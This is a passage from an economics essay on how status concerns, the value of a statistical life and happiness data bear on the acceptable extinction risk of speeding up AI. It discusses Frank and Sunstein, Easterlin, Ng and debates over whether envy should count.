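The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, finds such arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, but he says in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not defend that as the correct view overall. He argued in 2003 that, for those who also count future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

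In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how future people are counted. If the AI doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an almost endless future. If the AI does reduce mortality and the discount rate is low enough, the acceptable risk for a singularity rises above 90%, even with γ = 3. This is because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever and the future with AI becomes almost infinitely valuable.

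Jones's second example has no permanent population growth. The same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the population. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk for this. Like the 25% figure, this one doesn't depend on α.

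## Does the usual value of a statistical life understate what safety is worth to everyone?

Status concerns seem to justify extra caution about AI only because we divide what individuals pay for their own safety by 1 − α. In 2001 the economist Robert Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar correction for ordinary health and safety rules, and other economists soon criticized it. No one has tested this step on extinction risk, so the dispute over workplace safety is the nearest evidence we have.

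### Why individuals may buy too little safety

In Frank and Sunstein's example, two workers, Smith and Jones, can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week, earning more than the other at $100 a week, and earning less than the other at −$100 a week. The table shows what each combination of jobs is worth to them.

| | Smith takes the safe job | Smith takes the risky job |
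|---|---|---|
| Jones takes the safe job | $400 each | $450 for Smith, $300 for Jones |
| Jones takes the risky job | $300 for Smith, $450 for Jones | $350 each |

Smith and Jones each gain $50 by taking the risky job, whatever the other does. Both therefore take it and end up with $350 each, although they would have had $400 each if both had chosen safety. An economist who watched them choose would conclude that they value safety at less than $50 a week, when they actually value it at $100. A rule that made both jobs safe would cost each of them $50 in wages, but neither would fall behind the other.

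Economists make the same kind of inference on a larger scale when they estimate the VSL by comparing the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. Suppose wages are 2% lower in jobs where the yearly risk of death is lower by one in 1,000. A worker on $50,000 then gives up $1,000 a year for that added safety, which implies a VSL of $1 million. Frank and Sunstein accept this as a measure of what a worker would pay for safety when buying it alone, but they object to US agencies using it to judge rules that apply to everyone.

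They also assume that the people a rule protects pay for it, for example through lower wages. Some evidence supports this. When American states introduced compensation for injured workers in the early twentieth century, nonunion workers' wages seem to have fallen by about as much as the programmes cost.

### From $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million

Agencies valued a statistical life at between $1.5 million and $5.8 million when Frank and Sunstein wrote, and Frank and Sunstein took $4 million as typical. They proposed a range of $4.7 million to $7 million instead, basing each end on different evidence.

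The lower end is based on a Dutch survey, which implied that a family's own income must rise about 3.3% to make up for a 10% rise in everyone else's. Frank and Sunstein call this ratio of one third the elasticity of position, which is the same as α in the ratio form. They reason that a worker who would pay $1,000 for safety if buying it alone would pay about $333, or 33%, more if relative income were unaffected.

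They then halve the increase, because everyone in the same job at the same firm usually has the same level of safety and has given up similar wages for it. A worker who joins a safe firm therefore falls behind friends and neighbours but not behind colleagues. If colleagues make up half of the people a worker compares with, the increase is about 17%, which turns $4 million into $4.7 million.

The upper end comes from pay inside firms. If people like to outrank their colleagues, the most productive workers should accept less than they are worth to the firm in return for their high rank, and the least productive should receive more than they are worth to make up for their low rank. Pay would then rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar a worker brings in. In data Frank collected, pay rose by 70 cents among estate agents, 24 cents among car sellers and less than 9 cents among university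 research chemists, who work together most closely of the three groups.

Frank and Sunstein assume that estate agents, who see little of one another, don't care about rank, and that the missing 30 cents in their pay therefore has other causes. They add that 30 cents to the chemists' figure, which they round up to 10 cents, and get 40 cents. They take this to mean that a chemist would be indifferent between a $4,000 raise that nobody else received and a $10,000 raise for the whole department, so α is 0.6. After allowing for colleagues as before, they arrive at an increase of 75%, or $7 million.

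If the $4 million were a purely private value, one could recover α from these figures with the formula 1/(1 − α). An increase of 17% would correspond to an α of about 0.15, and one of 75% to about 0.43. Both are well below the values of one third and 0.6 that Frank and Sunstein start from, mainly because of the allowance for colleagues. If s is the share of a worker's comparison group who have made the same trade between pay and safety, the correct multiplier is

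(1 − sα) / (1 − α).

When s = 0, the correction factor is the familiar 1/(1 − α). When s = 1, it is 1. Wage studies then need no correction, because everyone the worker compares themselves with has already given up the same pay for safety.

This formula isn't in Frank and Sunstein's paper, but with α = 0.6 and s = 0.5 it gives 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which matches their upper figure exactly. Their lower figure is slightly too small. The worker who would pay $1,000 alone would pay $1,333 if everyone else paid $1,000. But if everyone else pays $1,333 too, the worker falls behind even less and would pay another $111, and so on until the total reaches $1,500. With half the comparison group at the same firm, the increase is 25% instead of 17%. On their own assumptions, the range should be $5 million to $7 million.

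Neither estimate of α is strong. Chemists' pay rises by only 10 cents for each extra dollar they bring in. For the upper estimate, Frank and Sunstein have to assume that rank explains 60 of the other 90 cents. Workers might also be insuring one another against turning out to be unproductive, or firms might be unable to measure who produces what, but they think neither explanation fits these occupations well. Still, if such causes explained 60 of the 90 cents instead of 30, α would be 0.3 and the increase only 21%. Frank and Sunstein call the figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and they claim with more confidence only that agencies should choose values near the top of the usual range.

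Frank and Sunstein also reject a larger elasticity, of 1, as too extreme to believe. Surveys that ask how much money a family needs to get along suggest this value, because the answers have risen about as fast as average income. If the elasticity were 1, people would lose nothing when everyone gave up the same share of income, and a government could provide safety "essentially for free".

### Comparing safety, and wishing others well

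The argument so far assumes that Smith and Jones compare their incomes but not their safety. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a response to Frank and Sunstein, objects that the correction could be upward or downward if people also compare other things or care about one another.

To check the objection with Smith and Jones, suppose that being safer than the other worker is also worth $100 a week, and being less safe costs $100. A worker who moves alone to the risky job then gains $100 in relative income and loses $100 in relative safety. The two cancel, so both workers choose the safe job without any rule, and the wages they give up for safety reflect its full value.

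If workers cared more about being safer than others, the problem would reverse. Suppose the safer worker gains $200 from the comparison and the less safe one loses $200, while safety in itself is worth only $20 a week, less than the $50 in wages it costs. Both workers would be better off in risky jobs, with $350 each, than in safe ones, with $320 each. But if Jones takes the risky job, Smith can get $420 by taking the safe one: $300 in pay, $20 for safety and $200 for being the safer of the two, minus $100 for being the poorer. If Jones takes the safe job, Smith is still better off taking the safe one. Both therefore end up with too much safety, and a rule requiring even more would hurt them.

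In general, let β be the share of the value of a little extra safety that comes from being safer than others. When everyone buys safety together, that share disappears, just as α disappears from the value of shared growth. For someone who had been buying safety alone, the multiplier becomes

(1 − β) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.4, a β of 0.2 reduces the increase in the VSL from 67% to 33%. A β of 0.4 removes it, and a higher β would mean the usual VSL is too large. Frank and Sunstein concede the point in principle. They say the bias against safety requires only that people care more about relative income than relative safety, which they expect because other people's safety is hard to see.

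The survey evidence mostly supports them. In a representative Swedish sample, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that people cared a good deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure or car safety did. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to ...*, an exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank puts health and safety "among the least positional of all demands". But β need not be zero. The Costa Rican students in the study by Alpizar and colleagues cared to some extent about relative position even in holidays and insurance. A β between zero and half of α seems a fair reading, which would make the correction smaller but keep its direction.

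Altruism is harder to assess. Frank and Sunstein's assumptions imply that their chemist would be willing to give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop colleagues from getting the same raise. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position* points out that some people would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries, and cites direct evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume. If people's pleasure in others' prosperity outweighed their loss from comparison, α would in effect be negative, and the usual VSL would be too high.

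Refusing to sabotage a colleague's raise is weak evidence that the raise does no harm, though. A decent person might refuse and still find that they could no longer afford a house near the good schools. Most of the harm Frank and Sunstein have in mind, such as having no car in Los Angeles, doesn't involve envy.

Someone who cares about other people's welfare as those people see it will value their spending and their safety in the same proportions as they do. This altruism raises both sides of the comparison by about the same percentage, so it leaves the multiplier unchanged. Altruism would lower the multiplier only if people cared more about their neighbours' spending than about their neighbours' lives, which seems odd.

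### Adding wage rank to the equations

The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi think the correction is unnecessary. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2002), they see no reason to believe that relative position matters much to personal decisions or to the evaluation of regulations. *Economic Position Does Not Matter* (2002), a fuller summary of their case that one catalogue lists under Crocker and Moran, adds more specific objections. Researchers can't tell from the data whom a person compares with, so they have to guess the group in advance. Most statistical studies find that the effects of such groups are small or can't be isolated. And any gain in relative safety may offset the loss of relative income.

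The claim about personal decisions is too strong. Frank and Sunstein describe a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite of women whose sisters did not have jobs. These women were 16% to 25% more likely to have a job themselves if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband did. The difference form predicts this effect, but the logarithmic ratio form does not. Comparison groups are hard to identify, which makes the size of the correction uncertain in both directions, but that doesn't make zero the best guess.

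Kniesner and Viscusi also argue that the correction hardly matters in practice. Agencies often report an optimistic and a pessimistic value for the benefits of a rule, and Frank and Sunstein's higher VSL falls below the optimistic one. It is plausible that nearly doubling the VSL would change few regulatory decisions, because many rules have costs far above or far below their benefits. In one case that Frank and Sunstein cite, a court objected to a ban on asbestos products that would have cost $23.7 million to save a third of a statistical life. That is about $71 million per life, far too much whether the VSL is $4 million or $7 million. In Jones's gamble with a 1% annual risk, by contrast, raising the value of a life-year from 6 to 10 years of consumption determines whether the society should start the AI at all.

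Their main empirical challenge came three years later from Viscusi and Kniesner (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*. They used a large survey of American workers and government figures on workplace deaths by industry and occupation to estimate how much more workers earn in more dangerous jobs. They then added each worker's rank in the state's wage distribution, either among all workers or among those of the same sex. They reasoned that if concern for rank hides part of the value of safety, the estimated VSL should rise once the equation takes rank into account, but it fell by 25% to 33%.

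*Behavioral Economics and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Kniesner, 2019) reviews what psychology might add to VSL estimates. It reads Frank and Sunstein as claiming that wage equations omit a relevant variable, workers' relative standing. On their account, workers accept a smaller premium for danger than they otherwise would because the premium also raises their standing. Omitting standing would then make the VSL look too low, and including it should correct the error.

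But wage rank is a poor control variable because it depends directly on the wage, which the equation is meant to explain. Suppose two equally skilled workers in the same state earn $50,000 in a safe job and $51,000 in a dangerous one. The extra $1,000 is the premium for danger, but it also raises the second worker's rank in the state. An equation that holds rank constant compares workers who earn almost the same amount, so it attributes part of the $1,000 to rank and less to danger. The estimated VSL would therefore fall even if nobody cared about status. If every worker lived in one state, rank would predict wages almost perfectly and the estimate would drop close to zero.

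A better measure of rank would solve that problem, but wages would still reflect what workers accept when each decides alone, whereas Frank and Sunstein's claim is about what people would pay if everyone paid. With logarithmic utility in the ratio form, workers with α = 0 and workers with α = 0.6 would choose the same jobs at the same wages if both groups valued a year of life equally relative to their own consumption. An equation fitted to those wages would give the same VSL for both groups, even though they would place very different values on a rule that covered everyone. The wage-rank result therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the collective claim.

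Wages could still provide a test if researchers compared workers with different social circles. Where nearly everyone a worker knows is in the same dangerous trade, as in an isolated mining town, taking a safer job at the same firm as everyone else barely lowers the worker's standing. According to the formula above, the VSL there should be up to 1/(1 − α) times as high as among workers who compare themselves only with outsiders, or up to 67% higher if α is 0.4. Miners may differ from other workers in how they feel about danger, so the test would need people who ended up in such places for reasons unrelated to risk.

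Kniesner also doubts, on common-sense grounds, that an extra $1,000 from an unglamorous job that may well injure you "really confers much additional social status". This would be persuasive if status meant the prestige of an occupation, but α depends on how the worker's spending compares with other people's, and a roofer can buy the same things with $1,000 as an accountant can.

Viscusi and Kniesner did find one comparison that raised the VSL. Their estimates rose by up to 20%, especially for older workers, when they accounted for where workers stood in the life cycle relative to others. This result doesn't bear directly on status, but it shows how much the VSL can change depending on which variables researchers include.

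### Do people offer more when everyone pays?

A more direct test is to ask people what they would pay for a safety device they buy for themselves, and what they would pay for the same reduction in risk if the government provided it and everyone paid. If α is 0.4 and people don't compare their safety with others', they should offer 67% more in the second case.

Surveys by Johannesson and colleagues (1996) and Svensson and Johansson (2010) found the opposite, that people would pay more for private safety than for public safety. A 2024 Swedish study of eight safety measures, with 2,667 respondents, had mixed results. People offered more for private provision of lights and anti-slip gear, but more for public provision of a phone app.

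On their face these results count against the correction, but how strongly depends on what else differs between the two situations. People may doubt that a public programme will work as promised, whereas they can inspect a device and decide when to use it. Some object to any new tax, whatever it funds. Altruists may hesitate to support a programme that forces others to pay more than the safety is worth to them. A respondent who imagines buying a device in a shop may also assume that many others are buying it too, in which case the private answer already leaves out some of the loss in standing.

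These other influences would have to be large. Suppose a survey found that the average offer was 30% lower for the public programme. With α = 0.4, the offer should have been 67% higher, so distrust, dislike of taxes and the rest would have to reduce it by 58%. That is possible for people who think poorly of their government, but it is a lot to assume to defend a theory. The assumption is easier to accept if α is smaller. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the public offer should be only 12.5% higher, and the other influences would need to reduce it by 38%.

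The mixed Swedish results are more informative than either earlier finding. Concern for relative income should favour public provision by a similar percentage for every measure, since a krona spent on lights affects a person's standing in the same way as a krona spent on an app. A general dislike of taxes should favour private provision for every measure. Neither can explain why people preferred public provision for some measures and private provision for others. Features of the measures themselves must have mattered at least as much. Perhaps people trust their own shoes more than a local authority but see little point in an app that few others have installed. If such effects can outweigh status concerns, we can't use the surveys to determine whether α is 0, 0.2 or 0.4.

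A cleaner survey would keep the device and the seller the same and change only what other people do. It would ask one group what they would pay if nobody else bought the device, and another what they would pay if a law required everyone to buy it at the same price. Taxes and trust in public programmes would then affect the answers much less. Respondents might still ignore small changes in standing, since most people don't think about falling behind their neighbours when they buy something as small as a bicycle light.

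### From safety rules to extinction risk

Some of these complications don't apply to extinction. Nobody can buy a private reduction in extinction risk, so it doesn't matter whether people prefer devices to programmes. Distrust of governments may affect what voters will support and may be a good reason to doubt that a policy will work, but it doesn't make survival less valuable. In Jones's spending model, such doubts belong in the estimate of how effective the spending is.

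The allowance for colleagues does apply, and it reduces the earlier results. Dividing 6 by 1 − α is right only if the workers whose wages produced that figure fell behind everyone they compare themselves with. If half their comparison group had made the same trade, a life-year is worth 6 × 0.8/0.6 = 8 years of consumption at α = 0.4, instead of 10. Comparisons of safety lower the value too. The table combines the two corrections, with Jones's private value of 6 as the starting point. (In the last column colleagues share the worker's safety as well as the loss of pay, so part of β has already dropped out.)

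| α | No allowance | Half the comparison group are colleagues | β = 0.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 9.3 |

Every value in the table is at least 6, but the values differ enough to change what a society should do. In Jones's model with logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, a society with α = 0.4 should never start the AI if a life-year is worth 10. If a life-year is worth 8, the society should run the AI for 20 years and accept an 18% risk of extinction. If a life-year is worth 7.1, it should run the AI for 29 years and accept a 25% risk. All three choices are more cautious than the 40 years and 33% risk that Jones found without status concerns.

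The α at which the society refuses to start the AI also changes, rising from 0.4 to 0.57 if colleagues make up half the comparison group and people don't compare safety. The survey average of around 0.5 lies between the two, so whether the AI should run at all can depend on how workers choose their friends. This sensitivity reflects how finely balanced Jones's example is more than the importance of friendship. The one-half share is Frank and Sunstein's illustration, not a measurement. VSLs estimated from things people buy for themselves, such as safer cars, would need a smaller allowance or none.

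Frank and Sunstein also discuss rules that cover only some people, which is relevant if one country gives up growth from AI while others continue. A safety rule for dental workers alone lowers their pay relative to everyone else's. The rest of the population gains whatever standing the dental workers lose, so the rule's value to society as a whole doesn't change, but the dental workers like it less. Similarly, if a country slows AI on its own, its people lose standing relative to the foreigners they compare themselves with. If half their comparisons were with foreigners, α were 0.4 and the 6 were fully private, they would value a life-year at 7.5 years of consumption when acting alone and at 10 when every country slowed down.

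Frank and Sunstein therefore expect more political resistance to piecemeal rules than to general ones. They admit that they have no evidence for this and that people seem to think narrowly targeted rules will benefit them.

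## What do happiness data say about the value of growth and of being alive?

Happiness surveys offer a second way to compare survival with growth that doesn't depend on wages or on how people buy safety. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued in 1987 that status concerns lead to too little public spending, later used such surveys in a paper on climate change. That paper is the closest published forerunner of the argument that status concerns make survival more valuable relative to growth.

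### Ng's argument about climate change

Ng (2010) argues in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* that avoiding extinction should count for much more than growth. Above a moderate income, growth adds little to a society's happiness, partly because people compete for position and their gains and losses cancel. Yet average reported happiness in most countries is 7 or more out of 10, which Ng considers well above neutral, so a year of life contains a lot of welfare.

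Ng gives another reason to prefer happiness data to the VSL. Natural selection favours survival, not welfare, so people may fear death more than their happiness justifies and pay too much to avoid it.

His simulation compares three policies. Welfare per person is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and total welfare also grows a little with population and technology. Under business as usual, consumption grows by 2% a year in the first century and 1% a year in the second, and expected welfare is 3,411.5. Under the second policy, emission cuts slow growth to 1.5% in the first century and raise it to 1.52% in the second. They don't affect extinction risk, and expected welfare falls to 3,395.6. Under the third policy, stronger cuts slow growth to 1.4% at first but also lower the annual risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points after the first century. Expected welfare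 rises to 5,014.3, 47% more than under business as usual.

This result depends mostly on the assumed extinction rates. The stronger policy lowers welfare by about 22 units over the first two centuries and raises it by 1,625 after that. The value of the years after year 200 is roughly 1 divided by the difference between the annual extinction rate and the 0.01% a year by which population and technology raise welfare. Lowering the extinction rate from 0.04% to 0.03% raises that value from about 3,333 to 5,000.

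By Ng's formulas, a far smaller reduction in the later risk, from 0.04% to 0.0398%, would be enough to make up for the lost growth. But if the planner also discounted welfare by 1% a year, the stronger policy would be worse than business as usual. Ng rejects such discounting because he thinks future people's welfare should count as much as ours.

In a second run, technology raises welfare faster, and Ng reports 9,861 for the stronger policy and 3,458 for business as usual. The business-as-usual figure should be about 5,080, because he left out the faster progress after year 200.

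The simulation has no term for status comparison. Adding one in the ratio form with α = 0.4 only raises the stronger policy's advantage over business as usual from 47% to 48%. The function also fits poorly with Ng's argument that people are well above neutral. At today's consumption, 1 − 1/c is zero, which makes life today no better than death in the simulation.

Ng also infers from the happiness data that curvature is high, "especially for utility calculation at the social level". But the benefit from growth can be small without shrinking quickly as income rises. In the ratio form with a constant α, comparison never raises social curvature, so Ng would need α to rise with income. His conclusion doesn't require high curvature, however, because a small benefit from growth is enough to make survival relatively valuable today.

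### Does growth for everyone raise happiness?

In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, pointed out that richer people were happier than poorer ones but that Americans as a whole had not become lastingly happier as their country grew richer. Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, test the modern version of this paradox by comparing countries' long-run trends in life satisfaction with their growth in GDP per person. In 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, an extra percentage point of growth goes with only 0.001 extra points of satisfaction a year. In 96 countries with about 14 years of Gallup World Poll data, the figure is 0.002.

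They conclude that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 or 500 years to raise happiness by one point. These times are long partly because one percentage point of growth is a small change. Kept up for a century, it makes people about 2.7 times as rich, which is one unit on a natural log scale of income. The two slopes are therefore about 0.1 and 0.2 points of happiness per log unit. *Does economic growth meaningfully improve well-being?*, a re-analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the same coefficients more optimistically. In a forum discussion, O'Connor agreed that the larger one implies a gain of about 0.14 points if a country like Ethiopia took 71 years to double its income.

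Much of the dispute concerns which countries to include. In 13 former communist countries, surveys began only near or after the end of the 1990s economic collapse. These countries grew by 5.1% a year and their satisfaction rose by 0.092 points a year, compared with 2.3% and 0.002 points in developed countries. Including them makes the relationship between growth and satisfaction clearly positive. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude them because the surveys cover the recovery but not the collapse. They add that among the 13, satisfaction did not rise faster where growth was faster.

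Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reject the Easterlin paradox. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, Wolfers compares each country's first and last survey, typically 18 years apart, and finds that satisfaction rose more in countries where GDP rose more. Defenders of the paradox reply that shorter periods mix long-run trends with booms and recessions, which both sides agree affect happiness.

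The data may be too noisy to settle this. The first of Easterlin and O'Connor's coefficients has a standard error of 0.002, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 points per log unit. The true relation could therefore be fairly large even though the estimate is not statistically significant.

In *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant (2022) thinks Easterlin has the stronger argument, though the evidence is less decisive for poor countries. Cash transfers to very poor people, for example, have a small effect on wellbeing that lasts several years.

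Research from 2026 has not settled the disagreement. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) argues that the paradox holds in poor countries too. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its average satisfaction fell. O'Connor adds that, even by the largest estimate in the earlier work with Easterlin, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. But that is a slope of 1 point per log unit of GDP per person, which is not small.

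Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, report that doubling income raises wellbeing by 0.3 points out of 10, or about 0.43 per log unit. The slope is 0.6 when they compare whole countries. Once they account for social variables such as health and social support, the effect of income is no longer significant in rich countries but remains in poor ones. The rich-country result is weaker evidence against growth than it looks, because growth may pay for better health, and holding health constant leaves that benefit out of the estimate.

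According to O'Connor, growth is more likely to go with rising happiness where inequality is stable or falling and social ties do not weaken. An AI boom that mainly enriched a few owners would not meet the inequality condition. Sarracino, Burger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When economic growth improves subjective well-being* that governments should aim at wellbeing directly instead of hoping that growth will deliver it.

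None of these studies covers growth as fast as Jones imagines. When a forum commenter applied the coefficient of 0.002 to a 14-point rise in the growth rate, O'Connor objected that such a rise is "rarely observed and never sustained".

### Comparison, adaptation and stricter grading

People get used to what they have (adaptation), so even if growth does little for happiness, comparison with others may not be the reason. In Plant's example, each new iPhone soon stops pleasing its owner, but it remains annoying that someone else has a fancier one.

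α should include only the effect of comparison, because only comparison creates a gap between private and social value. Suppose that a person's happiness rises by 0.43 points per log unit of their own income, but by only 0.2 points when everyone's income rises by the same proportion. If comparison explains the whole difference, α is 1 − 0.2/0.43, or 0.54. But if half of the individual gain wears off through adaptation, the lasting gain is about 0.22 points and α is only 0.08. Adaptation may be one reason happiness data have seemed to imply an α close to 1.

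The cause matters less for a choice between growth and survival than for the VSL. If growth for everyone adds only 0.2 points, it is worth equally little whether envy or habit cancelled the rest of the gain. For the VSL, however, people who foresaw that they would get used to a raise would already give up more of it for safety, so no correction would be needed. Plant cites research suggesting that people foresee such things badly, in which case they may buy too little safety even if nobody compares themselves with others.

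Another possibility is that people have become happier but rate their lives more strictly. The Gallup question asks them to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life, 0, to the best possible, 10. If the best possible life gets better, the same rung stands for more happiness than before. Prati and Senik (2026) give a formula for this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* For example, if the distance from worst to best grows by 10%, someone who would have reported an 8 before now reports 7.3 for the same level of happiness.

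Prati and Senik correct for such changes using American surveys that also asked people how satisfied they had been in the past. If people rated their satisfaction 7 five years ago but now remember having been at 6, Prati and Senik attribute the gap to a change in the scale, after allowing for a constant error in memory. The corrected series rises about as fast as GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. They acknowledge that adaptation would produce the same reported scores, and they don't try to measure how much adaptation and changes in the scale each contribute. Easterlin thought people form these memories by recalling that they had less money and inferring how happy they must have been.

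If people now grade their lives more strictly, that would raise the value of both survival and growth. Suppose each step on the ladder represents twice as much wellbeing as it did in 1960, the average answer was 7 both then and now, and life was worth living above 2 on the old scale. Today's 7 would then equal 14 on the old scale, and the average person's margin above the point where life is worth living would have grown from 5 to 12.

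### Which score is as good as being dead?

We can use an average happiness score to value survival only if we also set a zero point on the same scale. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* calls this the neutral point and defines it as the score equivalent to non-existence.

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the neutral point, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 with a mean of 2.82. The wording of the question explains much of the spread. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26 and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. The lowest estimate comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who were asked where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain,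 gave 2.39 for policies that save people from dying and 2.54 for policies that save them from non-existence.

For extinction, the questions about death are more relevant than the one about satisfaction, because a dissatisfied person may still be very glad to be alive. Most of the answers to them are below 3, except for the 6.05 from a question about the lowest level at which an extra year of life would be acceptable. All the samples except the last survey's are small, and several of the results are unpublished, including the estimate of 2 cited in the British government's guidance.

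Dupret and Plant find problems with every choice of neutral point. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. A neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, implies that extending the lives of the many people who score below it would do harm. A number in between avoids both results, but no theory supports it. They also suggest that the neutral point may differ between happiness and life satisfaction scales, and that for life satisfaction it may be up to each person to decide where it lies.

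Ng's average of 7 looks high for the ladder question. Finland, the top country, scores 7.764 in the 2026 World Happiness Report, according to index.vn's *Correlation between GDP per capita and life satisfaction*. In the 2024 report, according to Am I Normal?'s quiz page *Am I happier than average?*, the United States scored 6.7 and the world averaged 5.6.

### Survival and growth on the happiness scale

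Ng suggested that economists could estimate the ratio of total to marginal welfare directly from happiness studies, but he left the estimate to others. The social value of a life-year, in years of income, is

(average score − neutral score) / (gain in score per log unit of national income).

The scores and the slope already include the effects of comparison, so there is no need to divide by 1 − α. The table combines the American average of 6.7 with four of the slopes above. These calculations are rough, do not appear in any of the cited works, and apply international slopes to one country.

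| Gain per log unit of national income | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 2 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67 | 47 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 34 | 24 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

If Easterlin and O'Connor's main estimates are right, a life-year is worth more than the 6 in Jones's model, even with a neutral point of 5. If the slope is 0.6 or more, the neutral point matters as much as the whole Easterlin debate. In Jones's model with 10% annual growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, a society with a slope of 0.6 would never start the AI if the neutral point were 0. It would run the AI for 22 years and accept a 20% cumulative risk of extinction if the neutral point were 2, and for 72 years with a 51% risk if it were 5.

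The last of these results is impossible on the survey's scale, because the average score would reach 11 out of 10. If 10 is the most that anyone can attain, there is a limit to the risk worth taking, however rich people become. With a neutral point of 2, the best outcome would raise welfare from 4.7 to 8, which justifies a risk of at most 41%. The limit is 33% with a neutral point of 0 and 66% with a neutral point of 5.

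Ng doesn't believe in such a ceiling. He expects brain stimulation and genetic engineering to increase happiness enormously, and he treats this as another reason to avoid extinction. His reasoning holds if people will get these technologies anyway, but if they could get them only from a dangerous AI, the expected gain in happiness would be a reason to take the risk of building it.

Happiness data can also be checked against the VSL. If a person's own income adds 0.43 points per log unit, a private value of 6 implies a neutral point of 6.7 − 6 × 0.43, or about 4.1. Most of the surveys that mention death put the neutral point lower. If it were 2, the private value would be about 11, so either people buy less safety than their happiness warrants or the surveys set the neutral point too low. Ng's suspicion that people fear death too much would make this discrepancy harder to explain, because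 it implies that they buy too much safety.

The neutral point matters even more for the world as a whole. With the average of 5.6 and a slope of 0.6, a life-year is worth about 9 years of income if the neutral point is 0, 6 years if it is 2, and 1 year if it is 5.

### People near the bottom

Averages don't show that some people score near or below neutral, perhaps partly because they are poorer than everyone around them. Suicide may provide evidence about these people. Plant notes that people with low life satisfaction are more likely to take their own lives, so the scores carry some information about whether people find life worth continuing.

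One could test for the effect of comparison by comparing suicide rates among people with the same income who live among richer and poorer neighbours. A higher rate among those with richer neighbours would suggest that comparison lowers the value of being alive, as well as the value of extra consumption. The ratio form predicts a modest effect of this kind. With α = 0.4, someone who consumes a fifth of the average has a welfare of 6 − log 5, or 4.4. If everyone else's consumption doubled, that person's welfare would fall by 0.4 × log 2, to 4.1. A drop of this size would bring welfare close to zero only for someone whose welfare was already very low for other reasons.

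Even a clear pattern in suicide rates would be hard to interpret. Illness can lower a person's income and raise their risk of suicide, and rich and poor areas differ in their health services and how isolated people are. Suicide is also rare, so it is weak evidence of how much most poor people value their lives. Such evidence would be more relevant to deciding who should benefit from growth. Raising the incomes of people at the bottom faster than everyone else's would reduce the harm from comparison, while raising all incomes in equal proportion would leave it unchanged.

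## Should a decision-maker count status concerns at all?

A planner who values growth less because of status concerns treats people's discomfort at a neighbour's new car as a real harm, like smoke from a factory. Many people object that a society that gave up growth because of envy would be letting its most resentful members decide for everyone. If they are right, status concerns may not justify extra caution about AI.

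### For and against counting envy

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who defined social welfare by what people themselves want. Yet in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he argued for excluding envy, sadism, resentment and malice, even in people who had thought carefully and knew all the facts. He reasoned that utilitarians care about others out of goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Similarly, Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that a planner who looks only at amounts of utility can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism.

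The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count personal preferences, which are about what people themselves do or get, but not external preferences, which are about what others do or get. In the example from The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* entry, this means counting a person's wish to be rich but not their wish that someone else be poor. Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, because people's prospects would then depend partly on how much others liked them. H. L. A. Hart replied that excluding external preferences was undercounting. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, would also exclude them, but admits that including them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count.

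The strongest argument for counting envy is that it is painful. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and that we recoil from sadists because they do harm. By the same reasoning, the pain of envy is as bad as any equally strong pain, whatever we think of the person who feels it. Envy is also easier to defend than sadism, because an envious person mostly suffers rather than enjoying someone else's suffering.

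### Comparison without envy

Frank and Sunstein, who wanted a higher VSL for safety rules, considered two objections to counting status concerns. One is that people have a right to consume what they like, just as they may read left-wing magazines or refuse to floss, even if this annoys their neighbours. Frank and Sunstein answer with the example of job seekers who buy expensive suits to impress interviewers. If everyone does this, nobody gains an advantage. The job seekers might therefore all vote to limit suits to $300, and it would be odd to reject that limit to protect their freedom.

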